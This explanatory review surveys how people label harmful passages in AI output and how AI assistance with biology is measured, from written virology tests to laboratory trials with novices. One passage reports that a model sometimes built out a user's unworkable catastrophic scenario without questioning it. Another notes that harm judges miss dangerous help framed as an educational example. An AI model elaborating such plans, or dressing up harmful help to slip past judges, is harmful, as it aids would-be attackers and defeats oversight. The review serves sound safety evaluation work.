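$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\delta_{\text{observed}}}{\delta_{\text{expected}}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect alignment, 0 means no better than chance, and there is no lower limit. Unlike F1, gamma can count neighbouring phrases that don't touch as partial agreement. But it is undefined when one person marks nothing, which is a serious gap if the harm may lie in no particular passage. Kasner and colleagues use a separate score for those cases, 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of spans the other person marked. If a third annotator decided that no part of the recipe was responsible, the score against Ana's three spans would be 0.25.

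### Insults

Rude online comments provide an early test of whether people mark the same harmful words. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the words that make a comment toxic. Raters highlighted the toxic parts of comments that a majority of earlier raters had called toxic. On a first sample of 35 comments, average agreement (kappa), calculated character by character, was 0.61. On later samples of up to 1,000 comments, it stayed above 0.55.

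Much of this agreement probably comes from vocabulary. Most of the highlighted spans were single words, and the most common, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occurred hundreds of times. One of the 91 teams tried a word list, which doesn't account for context, and it scored 64.98 out of 100 on overlap F1, compared with 70.83 for the winning system. The list contained words that were common inside highlighted spans and rare outside them. A list of every word that raters had highlighted scored only 41.61.

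Systems had more trouble with phrases than with single words. Many lost points by skipping the "of" in "piece of crap", a kind of small word that FineHarm's grammar rule never labels. Longer spans were rarer, depended more on context and were harder to find. A bread recipe consists entirely of such spans. It has no word that stands out on its own as "idiot" does, and a word list built from it would flag "degrees" in a weather forecast.

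Some toxic comments ended up with no words marked as toxic. Raters could tick a box instead of highlighting anything if they thought a comment wasn't toxic or the whole comment should count. The organisers then kept only the characters that most raters had highlighted. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) found in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* that this left 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments without a span.

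*From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) reports a far higher share in a related dataset, part of which the competition had also used. Of its roughly 11,000 comments, about 5,000 had no span that most raters agreed on. One of these complains that people from Portland are moving to California and ruining the culture. None of its words is rude, and the contempt comes from the whole message. But the share was 6% in the competition and nearly half here, on comments from the same website, so it must also depend heavily on who the raters are and how the organisers combine their marks.

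As Schouten and colleagues point out, an empty result under the majority rule can mean either that annotators agreed there was nothing to mark or that they marked different passages. If one annotator marks the yeast, another the rise and a third the baking, no word of the recipe gets two votes, and it enters the dataset with nothing marked.

Raters also disagree about whether a comment is toxic at all, and this accounts for part of their measured disagreement about passages. For the 2022 dataset, five people marked toxic spans in 87 comments that at least half of the original raters had called toxic. The average kappa for spans was 0.48 over all 87 comments and 0.65 over the 31 that all five found toxic. This implies an average of about 0.39 for the other 56, in which at least one of the five found nothing toxic.

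### Where agreement is high

Later datasets suggest that agreement depends on how much of the harm comes from the words themselves. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) trained students over three rounds to label online posts and machine-written text. Three of the students marked the toxic spans, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle more than two annotators and give partial credit. This version is lenient when one person's marks contain another's, as Ben's contain Ana's, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a kappa.

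An alpha of 0.55 indicates moderate agreement, even though the typical span was one word. In a third of the texts with span labels, however, the students marked the entire sentence. This was in effect a whole-answer label, since it didn't separate the harmful part from the rest.

*MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) reports the highest figure, a kappa of 0.82 for word-by-word labels on 14,342 Urdu samples from social media, news sites and YouTube. The samples average only seven to nine words and mostly contain a single run of toxic words, so there are few ways to mark them differently. Also, 46% of the samples aren't toxic. If the kappa includes them, they raise it in the same way as the 180 words about the history of bread.

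Even so, a kappa of 0.82 suggests that the annotators marked mostly the same words, because unmarked text can't raise kappa above the overlap between the marks. People can evidently agree on where the harm is when a post is short and its harm lies in its wording. The best model, however, reached an F1 of only 60%, doing better on profanity (64.1%) than on offensive language that depends on context (58.7%).

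Labels that are consistent within one dataset may also reflect that dataset's own conventions. Schouten and colleagues trained a language model on HateXplain's labels and tested it on the competition's. It scored 25.7 on the toxic comments, compared with 64.4 for the same model trained on the competition's own data. A ready-made list of abusive words scored 46.1. The websites differ in vocabulary, which must explain some of the drop, but the instructions also differed. HateXplain's annotators were told to mark the words that could justify a verdict, while the competition's were told to mark the toxic words. Someone justifying a verdict of hate speech might reasonably mark the name of the group under attack, even though the name isn't an insult.

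### Errors and propaganda

When people mark something other than toxicity, the words they look for have less in common, and they tend to agree less. Kasner and colleagues had people and models mark mistakes in short reports written from data, such as weather forecasts. Seven of the researchers first marked the same 12 texts. Although they had written the guidelines, their average F1 with one another was 0.444 and their gamma was 0.399. The team then tested 230 paid annotators against the researchers' marks and kept the 50 who scored above 0.5, a threshold slightly higher than the researchers' average agreement with one another.

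Price is one reason to use models for this work. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with paid annotators and $3.60 with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. On the data reports, the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The models did worse on propaganda techniques in news articles. The best one reached a gamma of 0.20 against expert annotators' labels, compared with 0.31 among the experts before they discussed their differences. Even 0.31 is low, perhaps because the experts had to choose among 18 techniques as well as find the passages.

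Kasner and colleagues also checked whether the marks were correct. They accepted about half of a sample of the models' marks and 45% of a sample of the human ones. Even the accepted model marks shared only 24% of their characters with human marks of the same category, or 51% when category was ignored. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that a mark is wrong, because two careful readers may each notice a different real fault in the same text.

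Translation shows a similar pattern. In the October 2026 study by Almaghout and colleagues, people marked errors in translations from an annual competition. Their F1 with one another was 0.45 when two spans counted as a match if they shared even one character. Four language models scored 0.30 or 0.31 against the same people. On data from 2023, F1 was 0.51 between people and 0.39 to 0.44 between people and models.

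When the researchers counted shared characters instead, human agreement on the newer data hardly changed, at 0.43, but the models' scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.18. The models often marked roughly the right part of the text but started or ended their spans in different places. Three of the four models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so the strongest current models may do better. At least 80% of the positions that the models gave for their spans didn't match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words to locate each span.

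In the translation study, agreement between people was especially low for missing content, with an F1 of 0.20. An annotator can't highlight what isn't there, and Kasner and colleagues say span marking is poorly suited to omissions for the same reason. This problem also applies to procedures. The bread recipe leaves out kneading, which may matter more to a beginner than anything Ana or Ben has marked.

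About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic turned out to be in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. People agreed almost perfectly on the overall score here, with an alpha above 0.90, because the instructions told them to give zero for the wrong variety. The models rated the same translations highly because they were accurate. The error people agreed on was in the variety of the whole translation, not in any single phrase.

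### Agreement on whole answers

Ana and Ben agree completely about the answer as a whole but poorly about its parts. Real annotators don't always agree even about whole answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 1,050 answers from seven models by whether each answer went along with a malicious request. They gave the same label 92.57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.664.

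Kappa is so much lower than the raw figure because most of the answers were harmless. One annotator called 161 answers harmful and the other called 103 harmful, so chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. The totals also imply that both annotators called the same 93 answers harmful, which gives an F1 of 0.70 for harmful answers. That is well above the 0.45 for spans in translations, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

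People don't always agree better about a whole text than about its parts, as Ana and Ben did, and toxic language is an example. Students in the TRuST project agreed about as well on whether a text was toxic (0.56) as on which words made it toxic (0.55). In 2022, Pavlopoulos and colleagues noted that their kappa for spans was slightly higher than earlier studies had found for whole posts. Whether a comment is offensive is a matter of taste, but once people agree that it is, the offensive word is often obvious.

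The evidence is more consistent on how well models can replace human annotators. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled whole answers with a kappa of 0.825 with one annotator and 0.667 with the other, agreeing with each at least as well as they agreed with each other. When marking spans in translations and propaganda, models fell short of the agreement between people. A model's agreement with people on whole answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it labels spans, which matters for datasets such as FineHarm, where a model chose the harmful sentences.

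### Passages inside passages

Annotators sometimes disagree only because they can't mark overlapping passages. REMEDy lets spans overlap or nest. In the request "Explain how to steal from a church", the annotators mark "steal from a church" as a criminal act and, within it, "church" as the target. They also mark expressions that only look dangerous, such as "kill the lights" in "How do I kill the lights?", which they label "harmless". The dataset has 6,011 prompts and 21 categories, which cover malicious content, targets and these harmless expressions.

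Piano and colleagues argue that earlier datasets were too flat because they had only a single layer of highlighting. One layer can justify a verdict, but it doesn't show how an act relates to its target, or why the same verb is harmless in another sentence. Nested spans can include both Ana's and Ben's markings. Ben's "Bake it at 230 degrees for thirty-five minutes" can be labelled as a step, with Ana's "230 degrees" and "thirty-five minutes" labelled as quantities inside it.

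Nesting records only that one passage lies within another. It can't record a relation between two steps that lie side by side, such as the fact that dough has to rise before it goes into the oven.

The harmless labels, which mark alarming words the model should ignore, did help in training. Piano and colleagues tested their models on prompts that look unsafe but aren't. A version of Google's Gemma 2 trained on all the span labels judged 82% of these prompts correctly, compared with 64% without the harmless spans and 68% with whole-prompt labels alone. The gain was much smaller for a Mistral model, from 66% with whole-prompt labels to 70% with all the labels.

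REMEDy is weaker evidence about human agreement. People marked the first 1,000 prompts by hand, then corrected spans that a language model proposed. The agreement figures come from a later exercise, in which seven people rated a trained model's spans for 100 malicious prompts. Pairs of raters gave the same score 85.7% of the time on whether the spans justified the verdict, and 69.6% of the time on whether any were irrelevant. These figures don't correct for chance. The average score for justification was 2.89 out of 3, so raters who gave nearly everything top marks would agree about 80% of the time without looking at the spans. It is also easier to judge someone else's highlights than to mark the same passages independently.

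REMEDy marks requests, too, and a dangerous request doesn't always get a dangerous answer. Mishra and colleagues found that about half of their prompts carried a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Some of those labels referred to attempts to override a model's instructions, which partly explains the gap. Marking "steal from a church" in a request identifies what the user wants, but not which sentence of a reply would help them do it.

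### From insults to procedures

None of these studies asked biosecurity experts to mark the passages that make a procedure dangerous, so none of them shows how much such experts would agree. The agreement figures for insults are a poor substitute, because a word like "idiot" is usually rude and annotators can recognise that without knowing who will read the comment. A phrase like "two hours" is almost always harmless, and an annotator has to know who will read a procedure to decide whether the phrase matters there.

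Experts might do better than ordinary annotators because they know which steps beginners usually get wrong. But expertise didn't produce close agreement on propaganda. Two specialists who agree about the science could still imagine different readers, one with a laboratory and years of practice and the other with neither. They would then have good reasons to mark different passages, much as Ana and Ben do.

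Clearer instructions could remove some of this disagreement. Kasner and colleagues told annotators to mark the longest continuous span, a whole fact instead of a single word, which would bring Ana's marks somewhat closer to Ben's. If both had to mark every quantity and nothing else, they would agree completely, with a kappa of 1. High agreement shows that people can follow the same instructions, but not that the instructions pick out the words that help.

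## What do written tests of AI help with biology measure?

Marking passages is an indirect way to find out which ones help. A more direct way is to give people a task, let them use a model, and score what they produce. In biology, most of these tests are done on paper because laboratory work is slow and expensive. What we can learn about the model's text from a score then depends on what the graders look at. If the task were baking bread, they could score only the final answers to a quiz, check a written recipe against a list of required points, or have a baker read the whole recipe and judge whether it would work.

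### One wrong detail

Help is easiest to locate in a specific passage when a procedure contains a single planted mistake. LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks for language models, includes such questions, called ProtocolQA. The question writers change or remove a step in a published laboratory procedure and describe the bad result. The model then chooses a correction from a list. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) continues the series with questions in which the planted mistake must cause "an unambiguous negative result".

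A bread version might lower the oven temperature to 130 degrees, say that the loaf came out pale and wet, and ask the model to find the cause. If the model answers, "The yeast and the rising time look fine, but the oven should be at 230 degrees," all the credit is for the last seven words. Any annotator who knew the solution would mark those words, and deleting them would leave the cook with another pale loaf, so both methods identify the same passage.

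They agree partly by design. Models tend to suggest several changes to a faulty protocol, so Laurent and colleagues add an instruction to return only one important error. Without that instruction, a model could list ten possible faults, including the right one, and the user might have to test all ten to find it.

The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (a safety report released with the model), OpenAI describes rewriting 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to propose the fix itself. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a consensus score of 54%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. For a harder test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used that aren't available online, then created three subtle errors for each. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Even specialists often can't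 pick out the decisive detail, which may be only a few words long.

BioLP-bench comes close to testing whether a model can label the important details in a procedure, because the model must find a mistake that would ruin the experiment among changes that make no difference. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the best of four open-weight models found the fatal mistake 25% of the time. Stronger models probably do better, but a model that can't tell a fatal change from a harmless one has no sound basis for deciding which details are critical.

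In some of the tests in the same report, the model has to identify a missing step. The help can then be located in specific words of the answer, even though no specific words of the procedure contain the problem. For example, if a bread recipe leaves out kneading, a reader could mark the reply "knead the dough for ten minutes" as the help, but would find no faulty passage to mark in the recipe.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones that matter in practice. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' real requests to AI agents, describes a related benchmark whose questions come from edits scientists made to published protocols. Such an edit is close to a natural span label, because someone with a reason to care changed those words and left the rest alone. But people also edit for convenience, or because they have different equipment.

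### When every statement counts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) also covers troubleshooting, but its scores are much harder to trace. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions, many of which include images, cover practical problems in virus laboratories and leave out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Experts score about 22%.

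That figure is low partly because of how the test is marked. Each multiple-response question lists four to ten statements, and an answer scores only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges five of the six bread statements correctly scores zero, the same as someone who gets all six wrong.

This rule also magnifies differences. If a question has *n* statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of earning the mark is

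$$P(\text{correct}) = p^n.$$

On a question with six statements, a person who judges 61% of statements correctly gets all six right, and so earns the mark, about 5% of the time. A person who judges 81% correctly earns it about 28% of the time. A gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy on single statements therefore raises the score more than fivefold.

The VCT gives credit only for the complete set of correct choices. It does not score the model's explanation, which is where the useful sentences would be. Two models that chose the same letters would get the same score, even if one gave a clear diagnosis and the other wrote nonsense.

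### Novices with models, and models without novices

Whether people can get this knowledge out of a model and use it is a separate matter. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, studied it with SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices who had several models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks that people can do at a computer:

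| Task set | What participants handed in | Time limit per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | a design in six parts | 13 hours | 1 |
| World Class Biology | short written answers | 6 hours | 20 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | computer code | 5 hours | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | short or multiple-choice answers | 4 hours | 18 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | all the true statements in a list | 1.5 hours | 60 |
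| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | all the true statements in a list | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | all the true statements in a list | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | one option from a list | 1.5 hours | 28 |

Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long design tasks, usually one each. People working without models could use the internet but had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results. Those working with models could consult several from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

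Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the ratio of the accuracies themselves. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 0.18.$$

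That is about three and a half times as many correct answers, which is still a large difference.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Under the assumptions of the six-statement example, those scores correspond to judging 81% and 61% of the statements correctly. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score, including these two, where experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%. On the fourth, molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time weakens the comparison with experts, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups of novices, who had the same limit. The results for six of the eight task sets come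 from the same ten people.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, about twice what novices using models achieved, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% against the novices' 42.2%. For most task sets with the relevant data, the best model alone had the highest score. This comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, because a novice doesn't know beforehand which of several models will do best.

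Even so, the knowledge was available and the novices failed to get all of it. A model tested alone receives the full question, including every statement it must judge, while a novice has to decide what to ask and which replies to believe. If a loaf comes out flat and a beginner asks how long bread should bake, "thirty-five minutes" is a correct answer that doesn't solve the problem. If told the yeast's age as well as what happened, the same model might have identified the yeast as the cause. Labeling the passage "thirty-five minutes" wouldn't show that the beginner had asked the wrong question.

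Some novices may also have received the right answer and rejected it. Among participants with access to models, 83.1% tried to verify the answers and 51.9% were unsure which model to trust. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Any correct answer that a novice rejected would have given no uplift, because the novice didn't act on it.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices using models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation may help more on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

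Participants may also be poor judges of which help mattered. They most often rated explaining concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful thing the models did, and only 12% chose detecting errors. But in an analysis of their notes, access to models was associated with more corrections of major errors and no clear change in how often people explained their own reasoning. The estimate for corrections is very imprecise (an increase of 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67), and a language model coded the notes. In the same coding, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a direct report that they had none.

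The longest task produced no uplift at all. On Long-Form Virology, the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Everyone had received the published paper that the task was based on, which Zhang and colleagues think turned a search through the literature into an exercise in reading. This resembles the beginner with a cookbook, for whom a missing oven temperature hardly matters. The task had only about 15 participants, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. (The instructions also left out a section worth three of the ten marks in the final part. The researchers ignored those marks for people but not for the models tested alone, which makes that comparison unreliable.)

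### Plans scored point by point

Graders can assess the text more closely by checking a written plan against a list of required points. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the key steps with a detailed rubric.

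Anthropic describes a later trial in more detail in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", and missing any one gate would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

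A bread rubric could work the same way. It might award points for details such as quantities, kneading and tin size, with gates for the yeast, the rise and the heat. A recipe could earn nearly every point and still be useless because it lacked one word, "yeast". Gates resemble span labels, but they depend on what happens when a passage is missing, not on how alarming it looks.

Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview missed 4.3 gates on average, compared with 6.6 for ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol written with Mythos Preview missed two gates. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average number of missed gates fell below 1.8.

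A plan needs every gate, so small failure rates add up quickly. If the biologists with Mythos Preview had missed gates independently of one another, the share of plans with no critical failure would have been about

$$\left(1 - \frac{4.3}{18}\right)^{18} \approx 0.007,$$

or fewer than one in a hundred. At Anthropic's own threshold, the same sum gives 15%. Real failures probably cluster, because a careful person avoids many at once, but the basic problem remains. OpenAI makes the same point about biological experiments, where errors compound across steps and a single weak step can limit the whole project.

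A grader can trace each point to a passage in the plan or to a place where one is missing. But the plan is the biologist's work, not the model's answer. A correct step might have come from the model, a website or the biologist's own training, and an error might be a good suggestion that the biologist misunderstood. Five plans that Mythos Preview wrote by itself, using software tools, avoid this problem. They missed 4.0 gates on average and matched or beat at least about half of the plans that people wrote with its help.

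The system card reports how many gates people missed but not which ones. That information would bear on the dispute over details and arrangement. If nearly everyone missed the same three or four gates, a few critical specifics would account for most of the difficulty. If each person missed different ones, the difficulty would lie more in putting together a complete set.

On the VCT, Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, more than twice the experts' average. A model can score far higher than experts on troubleshooting questions and still not enable a trained biologist to write one complete protocol.

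### Judging the whole plan

Some failures show up only when a reader considers the whole plan. In another trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and how likely the plan was to succeed, and they rated no plan high on both.

The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. If a cook proposed baking bread over a candle, the model might supply exact quantities, a rising schedule and candle sizes. An annotator looking for operational detail could mark every line, but none of them would help because a candle can't bake bread. A score for the whole plan can reflect that failure, but the score can't be attributed to any one sentence.

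Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists work with the model and rate it on two scales. The uplift scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The feasibility scale ran from 0 (critical gaps) to 3 (a credible path from start to finish). The median uplift rating was 2, which meant specific help that saved an expert meaningful time. Several specialists concluded that the model helped most in the areas the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field, so the help may only have looked better there.

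### Alarming words without help

Human experts are scarce, so researchers often have software judge whether an answer is harmful. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, tested nearly 20 such methods. They count an answer to a harmful request as harmful only if some content in it meets three criteria:

- It is unsafe, meaning that its intent or likely effect is dangerous, toxic, unethical or illegal.
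- It is relevant, so it addresses the request and not some other topic.
- It is useful, in that it gives sound and effective help towards the goal.

Yang and colleagues apply the criteria to specific content within the answer because someone with bad intentions can ignore any warnings if one segment gives them the help they need. This is close to the idea that harm can be located in a specific passage. However, the test only compares scores for complete answers and doesn't mark any passages.

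If baking is the restricted subject, the twenty-word recipe meets all three criteria. A recipe for another forbidden dish would be unsafe but irrelevant. "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to baking bread", with nothing after it, is on the forbidden subject and relevant but useless. For each request, Yang and colleagues collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless answers included refusals, answers to other harmful requests, repetitions of the request and empty promises like the bread example.

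A judge earns half a mark if it scores all four harmful answers above all the safe ones, such as refusals. It earns the other half if it also scores them above the irrelevant and useless ones, or a quarter if the lowest-scoring harmful answer ties with the highest-scoring irrelevant or useless one. A judge that separated safe answers perfectly but rated everything else equally harmful would therefore get 0.75. The best method that relied on prompting a language model also got 0.750. It had some ability to tell useful answers from useless ones, but made enough other mistakes to score no higher.

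The judges had the most trouble with replies that agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. One judge's instructions explicitly classified such replies as safe, but it still gave them an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another gave replies that only repeated the request 4.66 out of 5, higher than the 4.01 it gave some harmful answers. All these judges ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. But FineHarm's example of a harmful sentence has the same problem, because it is only an introduction and gives no steps.

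Judges can also miss useful help when its wording looks harmless. LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model, gave an average score of only 0.082 to harmful answers that presented the information as an educational cautionary example. Methods that search for refusal phrases did worst overall, scoring 0.005 or less. They treat the word "illegal" as a sign of refusal, but it appeared in 15% of the harmful answers.

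Among the existing methods, ROUGE scored highest, at 0.823. It is an old measure that counts how many words of a reference answer also appear in the answer being tested, without accounting for the meaning of either text. It probably does well on empty promises because a one-line reply can't contain many of the words in a full set of instructions. ROUGE also needs a harmful reference answer for every request, which a system monitoring live conversations wouldn't have.

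Yang and colleagues had people check that the harmful answers met the criteria, so "useful" here means a reader found the help convincing. Any reader can see when an answer promises instructions but gives none. It is much harder to judge by reading whether detailed instructions would work, especially for someone who has never done the task.

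## What did laboratory trials show about which help mattered?

A grader can judge whether a written plan should work, but only an attempt shows whether a particular person can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in which people did laboratory work by hand, some with AI models and some without. The research group Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

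The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone first had four hours of training in using a model.

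The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the RNA in a sample. They modeled parts of a longer virology workflow, but the materials were harmless and participants never joined the tasks into one procedure.

Participants received a goal for each task and almost no guidance. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment on their own. They could try as many times as they liked.

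### Few people finished

Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was success at all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this good for the model group would occur about three times in four.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
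|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| The three core tasks together | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates for cell culture were 79.7% in the model group and 62.5% in the other group, with a P value of 0.025. This is weaker evidence than that P value would normally provide, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and didn't adjust for the multiple tests. If the models made no difference, there would still be almost a one in five chance of at least one P value below 0.05.

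The model group's lead in virus production may partly come from its lead in cell culture, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, about 26% of the model group and 21% of the internet group went on to produce the virus.

So few people finished all three core tasks that the main comparison could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

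After the trial, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a drop of about a quarter and a more than twofold increase, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

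Most experts had expected more, given how well models and novices using them had done on written tests. In a survey for a companion study, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the respondents' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a piece for the AI evaluation organisation METR that several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

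### Ahead at almost every step

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

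These 21 pieces of evidence are not independent, though, because anyone who finishes a task has also passed its earlier steps, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps. Participants could also pass at least seven of the steps without doing any correct work, by reporting that they had started or by requesting materials, even the wrong ones.

The models may have been especially good at helping people get started. That matters because a beginner who can't work out where to begin will never produce anything. This help probably comes more from the outline of a procedure than from any number in it. But in cloning, the group using models led at every step except the last and ended with slightly fewer successes than the internet group.

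In cell culture, the model group stayed ahead until the end of the trial. It succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The average includes people who never succeeded as if they had finished at the end of the trial, so the six days partly reflect the model group's higher success rate, not only faster work.

### Good instructions and wrong specifics

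The models seemed to help least where Hong and colleagues had expected them to help most. When planning the trial, they had assumed that models would add 27 percentage points to the success rate in cloning, where much of the work is choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer, and 5 points in cell culture, where people depend on their hands and eyes. The observed differences were minus 3 points in cloning and about 14 in cell culture.

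The participants' conversations with the models suggest a reason. For cell culture, people got step-by-step instructions. For cloning, a model had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular pieces and materials, and it often made mistakes. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than people without, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

Hong and colleagues describe the conversations only briefly. They report how much people used the models and contrast these two tasks, but they don't give a rate of wrong answers or trace failures to specific replies. METR lists this kind of analysis as an unsolved practical problem, because someone has to read hundreds of pages to notice where a model gave wrong advice.

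Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, later did some of this work for cloning in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They combined the conversations with the participants' laboratory notebooks and focused on one decision: which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. Participants could make this decision entirely at a computer, so a model should have been able to help.

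In the original trial, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had counted as choosing correctly. That suggested that nearly everyone got past the choice and then failed at the bench. But many of them had requested several pieces, of which the right ones were only a part. The notebooks show which pieces people actually used in their last attempt:

| Outcome in cloning, model group | People |
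|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose workable pieces and a workable method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the original 56 people, only 29 could have succeeded with what they had chosen, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the hands-on stage.

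The difference affects how much improved models could help. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen well and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished, twice the actual rate and well above the internet group's 18.4%. This estimate is optimistic, because people who choose carefully may also work carefully.

### A wrong word in a sound procedure

These failures support the view that help lies in critical details. Suppose a beginner with several kinds of flour asks a model which to use for a bread recipe, and it answers, "Use the rice flour and knead the dough for ten minutes." A baker asked to mark the error would mark only the word "rice", but that error is enough to keep the loaf from rising properly, because rice flour lacks the gluten that holds bread together.

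However, rice flour is a good choice for other recipes, but "rice" is wrong here because of the loaf the beginner wants and the steps around it. Similarly, none of the DNA pieces was defective, and participants had to find the ones that fitted together to make a particular product. The decisive words are easy to point to in this case, but whether they are right depends on the intended product and the other steps.

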